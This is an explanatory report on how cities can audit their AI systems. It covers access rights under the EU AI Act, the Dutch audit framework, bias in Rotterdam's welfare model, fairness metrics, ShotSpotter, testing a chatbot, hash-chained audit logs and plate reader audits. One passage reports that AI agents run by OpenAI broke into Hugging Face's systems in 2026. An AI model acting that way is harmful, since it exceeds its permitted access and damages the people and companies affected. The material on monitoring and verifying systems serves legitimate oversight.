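The European Union's AI Act gives some outside authorities access rights that do not depend on a city's contracts. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, such as the Czech Telecommunication Office, can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test it, where appropriate through remote technical access. The "provider" must give this access. The provider is usually the vendor but can be the city if it developed the system itself.

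Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and have either exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the documentation and data or found them insufficient. Confidentiality rules protect what it sees. Starting with the documentation and data is sensible for most city systems, since the Rotterdam journalists learned much less from the code alone than from the trained model.

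Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, request the documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a system has violated somebody's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. A test would be essential for a model like Rotterdam's, because no document could have shown how the score changed with a person's gender.

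These powers will not help cities much for some time. Under amendments made in 2026, most duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Many city systems, including ordinary information chatbots, will probably not count as high-risk. The two articles give no new powers to a city's own auditor, who still has to rely on local law and the contract.

### Privacy, security and secrecy

Operators have good reasons to be careful with welfare records and police data, but many of their objections are to publication, not to access. Rotterdam argued that fraudsters could game its model if the city released it. The journalists called this baseless because the most influential variable was age, which people can't change. They overstated this a little, since the model also counted how often someone had emailed the city, which people can change. But letting an overseer examine the model in confidence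 does not help anybody game it.

The usual way to guard against leaks is to have the overseer examine the data in a supervised room, on a computer without a network connection, while the operator checks that no personal records leave. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes such rooms for specialists who examine models, and read-only access to policies and other paperwork for general auditors. A city could divide its audit team in the same way. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who examine nuclear facilities on site. They also suggest that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass its secrets to competitors, because competitors try to hire those employees.

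Inspecting a system in a secure room protects the data but can give the operator too much control. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An overseer of city AI should be able to run its own tests and choose its own questions. The operator may check the results for personal data but should not be able to withhold an embarrassing error rate.

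An overseer can test a system remotely instead of on site. The overseer sends tests to a secure computing environment, which runs them on the real model and returns the results without releasing the model. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data. Remote access suits small cities, which could share one specialist team instead of each hiring its own. However, it is still difficult to design a connection that is both flexible and secure, and an outsider could reconstruct the model from some combinations of results.

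Pseudonymised records replace names and addresses with codes, so an overseer can link a person's score to the outcome of their case without knowing who the person is. Other details in the records can still identify people. Rotterdam's data included the number of days a person had lived at their address, and anyone who knew when a neighbour moved in might find that neighbour's record. The operator can round such figures or group them into ranges, but an overseer who needs the exact values to run the model should use them in the supervised room.

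Residents can help the overseer confirm that the model it is given access to, in a room or over a remote connection, is the one the city used. Under European data protection law, Rotterdam's welfare recipients could request their own risk scores and the variables behind them, and some shared the replies with the journalists. With the residents' consent, an overseer could enter the same variables into the model. If the scores do not match, the overseer is probably testing a different version.

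## Testing accuracy and unequal treatment

An overseer with access to a city's AI system still needs criteria for judging it. Without shared criteria, one auditor could approve a welfare model because its paperwork is in order, while another could reject the same model because it flags too many honest people. Auditors in several Dutch cities have taken their criteria from a framework for examining algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit body, published in January 2021.

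### The Dutch audit framework

The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit drew one up. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes how the court combined existing rules on privacy and IT security with advice from experts, then tested the result on three algorithms. The part on models and data was the hardest to develop because it covers most of what is new about algorithms.

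| Part of the framework | What the auditor examines | A fault the court found in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who is responsible, what the vendor has agreed to, and whether anyone monitors the results | The migration directorate had outsourced its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Model and data | Whether the data are complete and correct, and whether the results are biased | The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias |
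| Privacy | Whether the organisation assessed the privacy risks and collects only the data it needs | The police collected data on nationality that they did not use in the calculations |
| IT controls | Who can open or change the system, and whether there are backups | Six of nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data |
| Ethics | Human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability, assessed through the other four parts | The identity data office could not verify its check of passport photos, which might discriminate |

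The table lists faults reported in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Six of the nine algorithms failed to meet the basic requirements, and the three that passed were technically simple. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to the owners of vehicles, and the third sends cities signals for checking welfare payments.

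The court chose algorithms that affect many people and that it thought were most likely to go wrong, so its results don't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are unsound. The court's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), warns against such generalisations and explains the pass rule. The auditors scored the risk that remained on each important element, and one high score was enough to fail an algorithm. The rent allowance system, which had weak IT controls, therefore failed, as did the police system, which had problems in several areas. A council told only that a system "failed" cannot tell whether the problem is a poor password policy or possible discrimination.

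A pass is also weak evidence that an algorithm is accurate, because an organisation can pass by taking measures against the main risks without anyone counting the errors. Still, the framework leads auditors to some useful tests, such as comparing what goes into a system with what comes out. If 10,000 applications enter and the system produces 9,940 decisions, the auditor can look for the missing 60. The court found that organisations often skipped this comparison and assumed that everything had worked if they saw no error messages.

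The state secretary for digitisation promised to address the shortcomings, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions.

Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025) names the courts of audit in Rotterdam and Amsterdam among those that have used the framework. Rekenkamer Utrecht, the city's court of audit, also chose it, partly to compare its findings with theirs. The research firm PBLQ then examined five high-impact algorithms under the court's direction, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025). Rekenkamer Utrecht's main findings were that staff did not apply the city's guidelines consistently and mostly failed to follow up or monitor the risks.

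The researchers planned to study the five algorithms through interviews, questionnaires and documents. These methods can show that nobody monitors a risk, but not how many people an algorithm wrongly flags. Some councillors had also asked about algorithms used by the city's partners and contractors, but Rekenkamer Utrecht has no powers over those. If a city hands a system to a contractor, its own auditor may therefore be unable to audit it.

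### Selection rate, precision and false positive rate

To find out whether a system makes more mistakes with one group than with another, an auditor has to count people. Three measures do most of the work:

- **Selection rate** = people flagged / everyone scored
- **Precision** = people rightly flagged / everyone flagged
- **False positive rate** = people wrongly flagged / everyone who did nothing wrong

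Suppose a city's welfare model scores two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have broken the rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 50 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | 50 / 100 = 50% | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 50 / 900 = 5.6% | 140 / 900 = 15.6% |

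An honest person in group B is almost three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group A. The city can't defend this by pointing to more wrongdoing in group B, because both groups contain the same number of wrongdoers. The model flags only 10 more wrongdoers in group B than in group A, but it also flags 90 more honest people.

A single accuracy figure for the whole city would hide all this. The model is right about 1,720 of the 2,000 people, including the honest people it does not flag, so the operator could truthfully report 86 per cent accuracy. A model that never flagged anybody would be right about all 1,800 honest people and score 90 per cent. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a system that looks for wrongdoers when most people have done nothing wrong.

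### Why fairness measures conflict

It would be natural to demand that a model treat groups equally on all three measures. This is usually impossible when the groups differ in how often people break the rules. Take two other groups of 1,000, with 100 wrongdoers in group C and 300 in group D. The model finds half the wrongdoers in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are guilty:

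- In group C, it flags 50 wrongdoers and 50 honest people. The false positive rate is 50/900, or 5.6 per cent.
- In group D, it flags 150 wrongdoers and 150 honest people. The false positive rate is 150/700, or 21.4 per cent.

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, and wrongdoers are equally likely to be caught. But an honest person in group D is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. The selection rates also differ, at 30 per cent for group D and 10 per cent for the other group.

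The general relationship follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the share of a group that broke the rules, *r* the share of those people whom the model finds, and *v* the precision. Then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *r* × (1 − *v*) / *v*

If *r* and *v* are the same in two groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions, which are of little practical use, are a model that never flags an honest person and one that finds no wrongdoers. The city could instead lower the false positive rate in group D to 5.6 per cent, so that only 39 people there would be wrongly flagged. If the model still found 150 wrongdoers there, its precision would be 150/189, or 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in group C. Flagged people in group C could then complain that the city investigates them on weaker evidence.

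The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American software tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both could be right, because ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared something close to precision.

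No calculation can settle which measure should come first. For a welfare investigation, the false positive rate arguably deserves priority, since it measures how often the system flags people who have done nothing wrong. Precision matters more to a department deciding whether the investigations are worth the staff time. The elected council should probably choose the measure, and the largest gap between groups it will accept, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the operator can pick whichever measure makes its system look fair.

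### Two examinations of Rotterdam's welfare model

Outsiders have examined Rotterdam's welfare model in detail twice, first the municipal court of audit in 2021 and then Lighthouse Reports with the magazine WIRED in 2023. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, the city selected about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients for investigation.

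The court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concentrated on how the city managed the model. It reports in *gekleurde technologie* that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. The court could not trace how the welfare department had made its ethical choices, and residents could not find out what part the model had played in their invitation to a re-examination. The court also saw a risk of biased results because the model used low literacy, which can act as a proxy for characteristics the city should not use, such as ethnic background. The city's executive accepted all six of the court's recommendations.

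The journalists measured the risk that the court had warned about. After the long negotiations over access, they had the model and the records of 12,707 people on whom the city had trained it. They treated the highest-scoring tenth as flagged, as the city's evaluation did, and ran two tests on each of the model's 315 inputs.

In the simpler test, the journalists compared the selection rates of real groups, such as parents and people without children. Equal rates are known as statistical parity. Parents' share of the flagged group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But parents may differ from other people in ways that also affect the score. So in the other test, the journalists made copies of the data, marked everyone in one copy as a parent and everyone in another as a non-parent, and scored both. With these copies, having one child raised a person's representation among the flagged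 by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap between parents and others came from other characteristics, such as having been in a relationship.

The second test could also detect an effect that the first one missed. When the journalists repeated their work on synthetic records, men were slightly more likely than women to be in the flagged group. Yet changing only a person's gender from male to female clearly raised the score. Other characteristics more common among men had offset the penalty for being a woman. In the copying test on the real training data, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

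Language made a larger difference. With everyone's Dutch set to poor, Lighthouse Reports found that people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as with everyone's Dutch set to good. The penalties also added up. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, follows a typical 30-year-old man who starts at place 16,815 on the list, where people above about place 27,000 risk investigation:

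| Change to his record | Places moved | New place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

None of these changes is evidence of wrongdoing. Their effects depend on the order in which they are made and on the rest of the person's record, because each tree checks different variables depending on the results of earlier checks. The same change might have a much smaller effect, or the opposite effect, for another person.

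Some of the inputs were also poor. Caseworkers' general comments entered the model as 1 if they had written anything and 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect. About half the people had the code "0" for their native language, and the city did not know what that code meant. An auditor could find faults like these by comparing a few dozen records with the manual, before running any statistical test.

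The journalists acknowledged that their tests had limits. Changing one characteristic at a time can produce profiles that match almost no real people, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The city retrained the model every year, so the results apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021. Most importantly, the city withheld data on outcomes, and without it, unequal selection rates do not prove that the model was wrong more often about one group.

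Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, although the councillor Richard Moti had insisted in 2021 that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city told the journalists that it had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up. It concluded that the Dutch language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but noted that some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy.

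Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to mid-2021 and cites the city's explanation that it could not eliminate the bias, while WIRED dates it to late 2021 and says it followed a critical external ethics review. Both dates fall after the court of audit's report and well before the journalists published, so the journalists mainly contributed by showing how large the differences had been. The court later examined the city's algorithms again at the council's request, and its criticism was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* describes how Amsterdam also tried to build a fair welfare model and abandoned it.

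### When only the suspects have outcomes

Even if Rotterdam had released its outcomes, they could have misled the journalists, because they covered only people the city had investigated. About half the people in the model's training records had committed a violation, compared with about 21 per cent of people the city picked at random. Among 30,000 recipients, the first rate would mean 15,000 rule-breakers and the second about 6,300.

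The gap arises because investigators do not normally choose people at random. Rotterdam also acted on anonymous tips and checked whole categories of people, such as all the men in one postcode area. Suppose the city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds that 210 broke the rules. It investigates 1,000 women after tips from neighbours and finds that 500 did. A model trained on these files will predict that women are more than twice as likely to break the rules, even if the true rate is 21 per cent for both men and women. Guided by the model, the city then investigates more women and finds more violations among them, which go into next year's training data.

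The Algemene Rekenkamer gives the related example of a city that has looked harder for people who hide that they live with a partner than for other offenders. The city's records will contain more cases of that kind, and a model will become better at finding them. If mostly women commit this offence, the city will end up checking women more.

A group can also be underrepresented in the data. People under 27 should have made up about 880 of Rotterdam's training records, but they made up only 52. Age had the strongest effect on the score, so the model was penalising young people based on very few examples.

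Random investigations can fix much of this, because they include people whom nobody suspected. In the earlier example of groups A and B, an auditor who sees only the investigated files knows that the model was right about 50 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 200 in group B. The auditor can calculate the precision from these figures but not the false positive rate, which also depends on how many of the unflagged people were honest.

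The auditor could then have the city investigate a random sample of unflagged people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged people | 900 | 800 |
| Random sample investigated | 180 | 160 |
| Violations in the sample | 10 | 8 |
| Estimated violations among all unflagged people | 10 / 180 × 900 = 50 | 8 / 160 × 800 = 40 |
| Violations among flagged people | 50 | 60 |
| Estimated violations in the whole group | 100 | 100 |

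The auditor now estimates that each group has 900 honest people, which gives false positive rates of 5.6 and 15.6 per cent. With samples this small, the number of violations found could easily be several higher or lower, but that would change the estimated number of honest people only slightly.

Random checks burden residents. If 21 per cent of welfare recipients have broken a rule, about 79 of every 100 people the city picks at random will have done nothing wrong. Some Rotterdam investigations involved home visits in which inspectors reportedly counted toothbrushes. Nobody should have to go through that just to produce a statistic, and a document check will often be enough. Inspectors should also not know whether the model or chance selected a file, because they may search harder where they expect to find something.

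Rotterdam was already carrying out random checks alongside the model, so the city may have had the data to test it properly. The journalists could not use those checks because they did not know which people in the training data the city had picked at random. An official auditor should ask early for the column that records this, since it costs the city nothing to provide and could be more useful than all the source code.

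### Does the system help?

A fair system can still be too inaccurate to be useful. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If this means one and a half times as many violations found, the model would have found about 32 in 100 investigations, against 21 with random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, judging by another of the city's performance measures, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the figure of 32 is right, since 11 more cases would help a department with few investigators. But 68 of the 100 people investigated would still have done nothing wrong, and they would have come disproportionately from certain groups.

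Chicago provides a test of usefulness with much larger numbers. Its police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that locates bangs that sound like gunfire. The company's staff listen to the recordings before they alert the police. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, examined what officers recorded after the alerts between January 2020 and May 2021:

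- The police received 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots.
- They recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them.
- In 4,556 cases, the outcome indicated evidence of a gun-related crime.

The Inspector General found that officers recorded evidence of a crime in 4,556 of 50,176 alerts, or 9.1 per cent. Among alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9 per cent. It would have been about 26 per cent if officers had found evidence in all 8,346 cases without a recorded outcome, which is very unlikely. By any of these calculations, officers found no evidence of a crime in most cases. The Inspector General could match only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 per cent, to a documented investigatory stop.

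The company replied that the report did not cast doubt on its accuracy, which it said an independent audit had put at 97 per cent based on customer feedback. It was right that the two figures measure different things. The 9.1 per cent is not the share of alerts that were real gunshots, because someone can fire a gun into the air and drive off without leaving a casing that an officer can find in the dark.

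A worse problem with the 97 per cent figure is that it depends on the police reporting errors. An officer who finds nothing on an empty street usually can't tell whether the microphones picked up a gunshot or a firework, and if the officer reports nothing, the alert does not count as an error. New York's OTI treated silent chatbot users in a similar way. To estimate accuracy, a city could have people set off blanks and fireworks at times and places unknown to the vendor, then count how many of each the system reports as gunfire.

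Measuring the system's usefulness requires a comparison with what the police would have done without it. A faster response might save a wounded person's life even if the officers never find the gun, and the Inspector General's count does not capture that benefit. But each response takes officers away from other calls. A city that introduces such a system in some districts before others, in random order, could compare response times, arrests and survival in districts with and without it. Chicago's sensors covered 12 of its 22 police districts, mostly Black and Latino areas on the South and West Sides, so a simple comparison with the other districts would mix the effect of the sensors with the effects of many other differences.

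The Inspector General also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. A false alert can therefore harm residents who were nowhere near the noise, and an audit that only checks each alert against its outcome would miss this harm.

Chicago kept the system for another three years. Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised during his 2023 campaign to end the contract, and the city switched the sensors off in September 2024, although most of the city council wanted to keep them.

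### How many questions to ask a chatbot

A chatbot that informs residents flags nobody, so the auditor's main concern is how often its answers are right. The auditor can have experts mark a random sample of answers from the log. The size of the sample depends on how precise the result has to be:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *p* is the accuracy the auditor expects and *E* is the margin of error. The number 1.96 means that about 95 of 100 such samples would come within the margin. If the auditor expects an accuracy of about 90 per cent and wants to estimate it to within 3 percentage points:

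*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 384.2

The auditor rounds this up to 385. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many questions, about 1,540, while a sample of 100 would give a margin of about 6 points. The total number of questions residents ask hardly affects the sample size if the total is large, but a chatbot that receives few questions needs a slightly smaller sample. New York's MyCity chatbot received about 2,200 questions in two months, and an auditor could have reached a 3-point margin for that period with about 330 of them.

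These calculations assume that the questions are sampled at random. If the operator chooses the 385 questions itself, the auditor cannot calculate a margin of error. The log must also be complete, including refusals and questions on which the system crashed.

Two people should mark each answer independently, and a third can decide where they disagree. The auditor should report wrong, incomplete and refused answers separately, because a refusal means a resident has to telephone the city, while a wrong answer may lead them to break the law. Dangerous answers may be too rare to appear in the sample. If the auditor finds none among 385 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8 per cent, which at MyCity's level of use would be roughly nine dangerous answers a month. Auditors therefore need to write additional questions about subjects where a mistake could do serious harm, such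 as evictions and wages, and keep those results out of the accuracy estimate.

A random sample also can't show whether the chatbot is consistent. Two chatbots can both be 90 per cent accurate even if one always fails on the same tenth of the questions and the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question. A resident who asks the second chatbot again will usually get a correct answer. The first chatbot's operator needs to correct particular documents, while the second's has a problem with the whole system.

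The auditor can distinguish them by choosing 50 questions from the sample and asking each one ten times. Each attempt should start a new conversation, because the chatbot may otherwise build on its previous answer. The first chatbot will answer about 45 questions correctly all ten times and the other 5 or so incorrectly every time. The second will answer only 17 or 18 questions correctly all ten times, because the chance of ten correct answers to any one question is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). The 500 answers do not count as a random sample of 500 for estimating accuracy, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

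Next, the auditor writes several versions of each question with the same meaning, for instance in lower case, with a spelling mistake, or in the word order of someone still learning the language. Another person should confirm that the meaning has not changed. The auditor then asks each version ten times. If the chatbot is right in 9 of 10 attempts with the original wording and 8 of 10 with the new one, chance could easily explain the difference. If it is right in 9 of 10 and then 2 of 10, the wording probably caused the difference. MyCity's auditors found that moving one word could change the answer. Repeating both versions would have shown how much of the change came from the wording.

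The same method can reveal unequal treatment of residents who speak different languages. A general sample of 385 questions might contain only 20 in Spanish, which would leave a margin of error of around 13 points for Spanish speakers. The auditor would do better to translate all 385 questions and have the chatbot answer them in both languages. If it gets 90 per cent right in English and 80 per cent in Spanish, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the auditor can look for the cause in the 38 or more questions that the chatbot got wrong only in Spanish.

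## Records that show how the system was used

An auditor can test how a city's AI system behaves, but needs an audit log to find out how staff have used it and on whom. The log records who used the system, when, for what stated reason and with what result. Most of the experience with such logs comes from American police departments, whose licence plate reader systems record officers' searches. In 2025 and 2026, city auditors, state officials, police departments and residents reviewed millions of these records. They found some searches that broke the law and many more whose purpose nobody could establish.

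### What each entry should contain

Suppose a welfare department uses a risk score, and a resident complains a year later that it singled her out unfairly. An overseer can reconstruct what happened if the log entry for her file has these fields:

| Field | What the overseer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time | Put events in order and match them with other records |
| User | Question the employee, or notice that one account is unusually active |
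| Stated reason | Compare it with the case file |
| Input, or a reference to it | Run the same data through the system again |
| Model version | Use the right version for the rerun |
| Output | Check that the rerun gives the same result |
| Human decision | See whether the employee followed the output and what happened to the resident |

A log that refers to a resident's data instead of copying them saves the city from keeping a second copy of sensitive data, but the reference has to lead to the data as they were when the system scored her. If it leads to her current file and she has since had a child, a rerun may give a different score even though the system worked as designed.

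The software often doesn't record what people decide, because they make the decision elsewhere. WAMC's *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (2026) describes a 60-day audit in Troy, New York, where councillor Noreen McKee wanted the police to delete license plate data after 48 hours instead of 30 days. The police provided a log of 826 searches in 81 cases, along with details of the 30 cases that led to an investigation, an arrest or recovered property. In 18 of those 30, they had searched within two days of the incident. McKee complained that they had not supplied the date of the report or the outcome for the other 51 cases. The mayor replied that the council had received exactly what it asked for. She may be right about the log, but a log of searches alone can't show how often the police needed older data.

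Some systems take several steps by themselves. Emil, the software robot in Prague 8, looks up a car's owner in a register and then sends a demand for payment. The log for such a system needs to record each action and the permission the system used to take it, such as "read vehicle register, traffic department account". If a demand reaches the wrong person, the overseer can see which step failed. The register and the mail system should write these entries themselves, because a language model's account of what it did may be wrong.

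### Making later changes visible

Someone with administrator rights can usually edit a log. Paris Lewbel, a spokesperson for the license plate reader company Flock Safety, said the company had built an "immutable audit log", according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*. That may be true, but a city can't verify it unless someone outside the company can detect changes to the log.

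Fingerprints make this possible. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same fingerprint. In a chained log, the system calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

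fingerprint *n* = H(record *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

H is the formula, and the first record uses an agreed starting value. The overseer keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint.

Suppose a log contains five license plate searches, and the officer left the reason for the third search blank. Someone later types "stolen car" into that field. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

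| Record | Stated reason | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burglary | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Missing person | a94b | a94b |
| 3 | Blank, later "stolen car" | 30d8 | e527 |
| 4 | Robbery | 5f62 | 1b9c |
| 5 | Hit and run | c8a3 | 66f0 |

If the person changes only the reason, record 3 no longer matches its fingerprint. If they also replace that fingerprint with e527, record 4 stops matching, because the system calculated record 4's fingerprint, 5f62, using record 3's old one, 30d8. They can then recalculate the fingerprints of records 4 and 5, which takes a fraction of a second and makes the log consistent again. But the log's last fingerprint is now 66f0, which doesn't match the overseer's copy, c8a3.

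A mismatch between fingerprints proves that something changed but doesn't show what. An overseer who keeps one fingerprint per day can narrow the change to a single day, and a backup copy would show the original entry. The overseer should collect fingerprints often, because an operator who hands one over each month can rewrite anything recorded since the last one without detection. A city can still delete old records, because checking a record requires only that record and the fingerprint before it.

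The method does not show that entries were true or complete when the system wrote them. If an officer types "stolen car" while looking for his ex-girlfriend, the chain preserves the false reason. A search that the system never logged leaves no gap in the chain. According to City of Pleasanton (2026), the Californian city's older plate reader system did not record searches by other agencies. An audit therefore could not have revealed a search by a federal agency that the city had mistakenly listed as a state agency.

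Access through the vendor is even harder to check. San Diego's privacy advisory board found "no practical independent way to confirm" whether outsiders had accessed plate data that Flock stores on Amazon's servers (City of San Diego, 2025). The board recommended that Flock attest at least once a year that no outsiders had. A false attestation might help the city in court, but the city couldn't tell from the attestation alone whether it was true.

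### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor can also take the fingerprint of a model file while testing it. If the live system then records the fingerprint of its loaded model file in every log entry, anyone can check whether the two match. The fingerprint should cover everything that affects the result, including a chatbot's instructions and documents or a risk score's cut-off. Otherwise a department could lower the cut-off and flag twice as many people without changing the fingerprint.

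A faulty or rigged system could record the old fingerprint while running a new model, so the overseer also needs to check a sample of live cases. The overseer picks random entries from the log, runs their inputs through the audited copy and compares the results with the logged outputs. A risk score should normally be the same both times. If 300 random scores all match, it is unlikely that more than 1 per cent of all the scores differ from what the audited model would have given.

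A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the overseer has to ask both versions the same questions repeatedly and compare how often each fails. This will reveal a large change but may miss a small one.

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Later methods are faster, but a proof still takes far more computing than the run itself. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 300 answers would take 75 hours, which a city might accept for a yearly check but not for every resident's question. A proof also doesn't show whether the answer was correct.

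### What plate reader logs revealed

Licence plate readers photograph cars and record the time. Police officers can search these records to find out where a car has been, and they often search records from other cities' cameras as well as their own. Flock is the largest American vendor and has contracts with an estimated 7,000 police agencies, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026).

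In June 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that a Texas sheriff had used license plate cameras in a Chicago suburb to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion. NPR Illinois' *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (2025) reports that he considered this and hundreds of other searches illegal under state law. His office then audited data sharing at 12 local police agencies. According to WAND, the office found in August that the company Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras, and Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut off that access.

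*License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out* (Markoff, Tressel and Jones, 2025) reports that Flock's chief legal officer blamed a communication error and that the company paused its work with federal agencies. The city of Evanston switched off its 19 cameras and gave notice to end its contract, citing Flock's admission that it had not set up separate permissions for federal users in a pilot programme. Springfield, the state capital, kept its cameras, according to Illinois Times. A week later, Giannoulias found that the police in Forest Park had themselves given the border agency access, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois audit finds Forest Park police shared license plate reader data* (2025).

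In May 2026, San Francisco's police found that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information between police agencies, had searched the city's license plate data on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law forbids. Techdirt's *Cops Continue To Prove They Can’t Be Trusted With Surveillance Tech* quotes the police department's figures of 299 improper searches in about a year, or 0.005 per cent of the total, which implies about 6 million searches altogether. The department cut off the center's access, but the police chief, Derrick Lew, said it did not know which of the searches had produced a match, and so could not tell what the center had passed on (KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026)).

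The same requests went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Many of those agencies could presumably have found the requests in their own logs. Menlo Park found them only after San Francisco's announcement. In May 2026, Menlo Park officials had claimed to have reviewed all searches from 2025 and found no misuse, The Almanac reports. In June, the city's police examined 214,147 searches by the center, going back to February 2025. About 700 (0.33 per cent) broke the department's policy, judging by the reasons in the log.

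Menlo Park's first review failed even though its sample was large enough. The reviewers may have been looking for immigration cases, while these searches concerned fugitives, violent crime, trafficking and crimes against children. The Los Angeles police ran a similarly narrow check in July 2025, when they searched their logs for "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) and found neither. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General notes in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) that the check did not cover other agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. It could have missed a search that mentioned only the border agency found in Illinois.

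The entries San Francisco's auditors reviewed happened to name the agencies behind the requests (San Francisco Police Commission, 2026). If an officer runs a search as a favour and phones a federal agent with the result, the entry may not show that agent's involvement. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, calls this "side-sharing" in *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026). According to its report, the logs identify the agency that searched but not who finally received the data.

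### Searches without a valid reason

Several audits produced figures on improper or poorly explained searches:

| Where | Searches examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | About 6 million | 299 improper (0.005%) |
| Atlanta | 115,578 | 79 flagged for investigation (0.07%) |
| Menlo Park | 214,147 by the regional center | About 700 against policy (0.33%) |
| One agency in San Mateo County | Searches of its data by Californian agencies in 2025 | 13.1% gave only "Investigation" as the reason |
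| Austin | Four quarters in 2024 and 2025 | From 11% to over 20% had no case number or clear reason |

The small percentages are for searches that reviewers identified as improper or suspicious, while the large ones are for entries too vague to judge. If 2 of the 1,000 searches in a log are clearly improper and another 130 have no usable reason recorded, the improper share could be between 0.2 and 13.2 per cent.

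The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) mentions "some instances" of searches with no case number and some with no apparent reason, but does not quantify them. The percentages became public in June 2025 through an assistant police chief's email, which The Austin Chronicle obtained just before the council was due to vote on renewing the programme and reported in *Emails Reveal Improper Use by APD of License Plate Reader Program*. The auditors wrote that the department's own orders require a case number, but the assistant chief wrote that no policy did.

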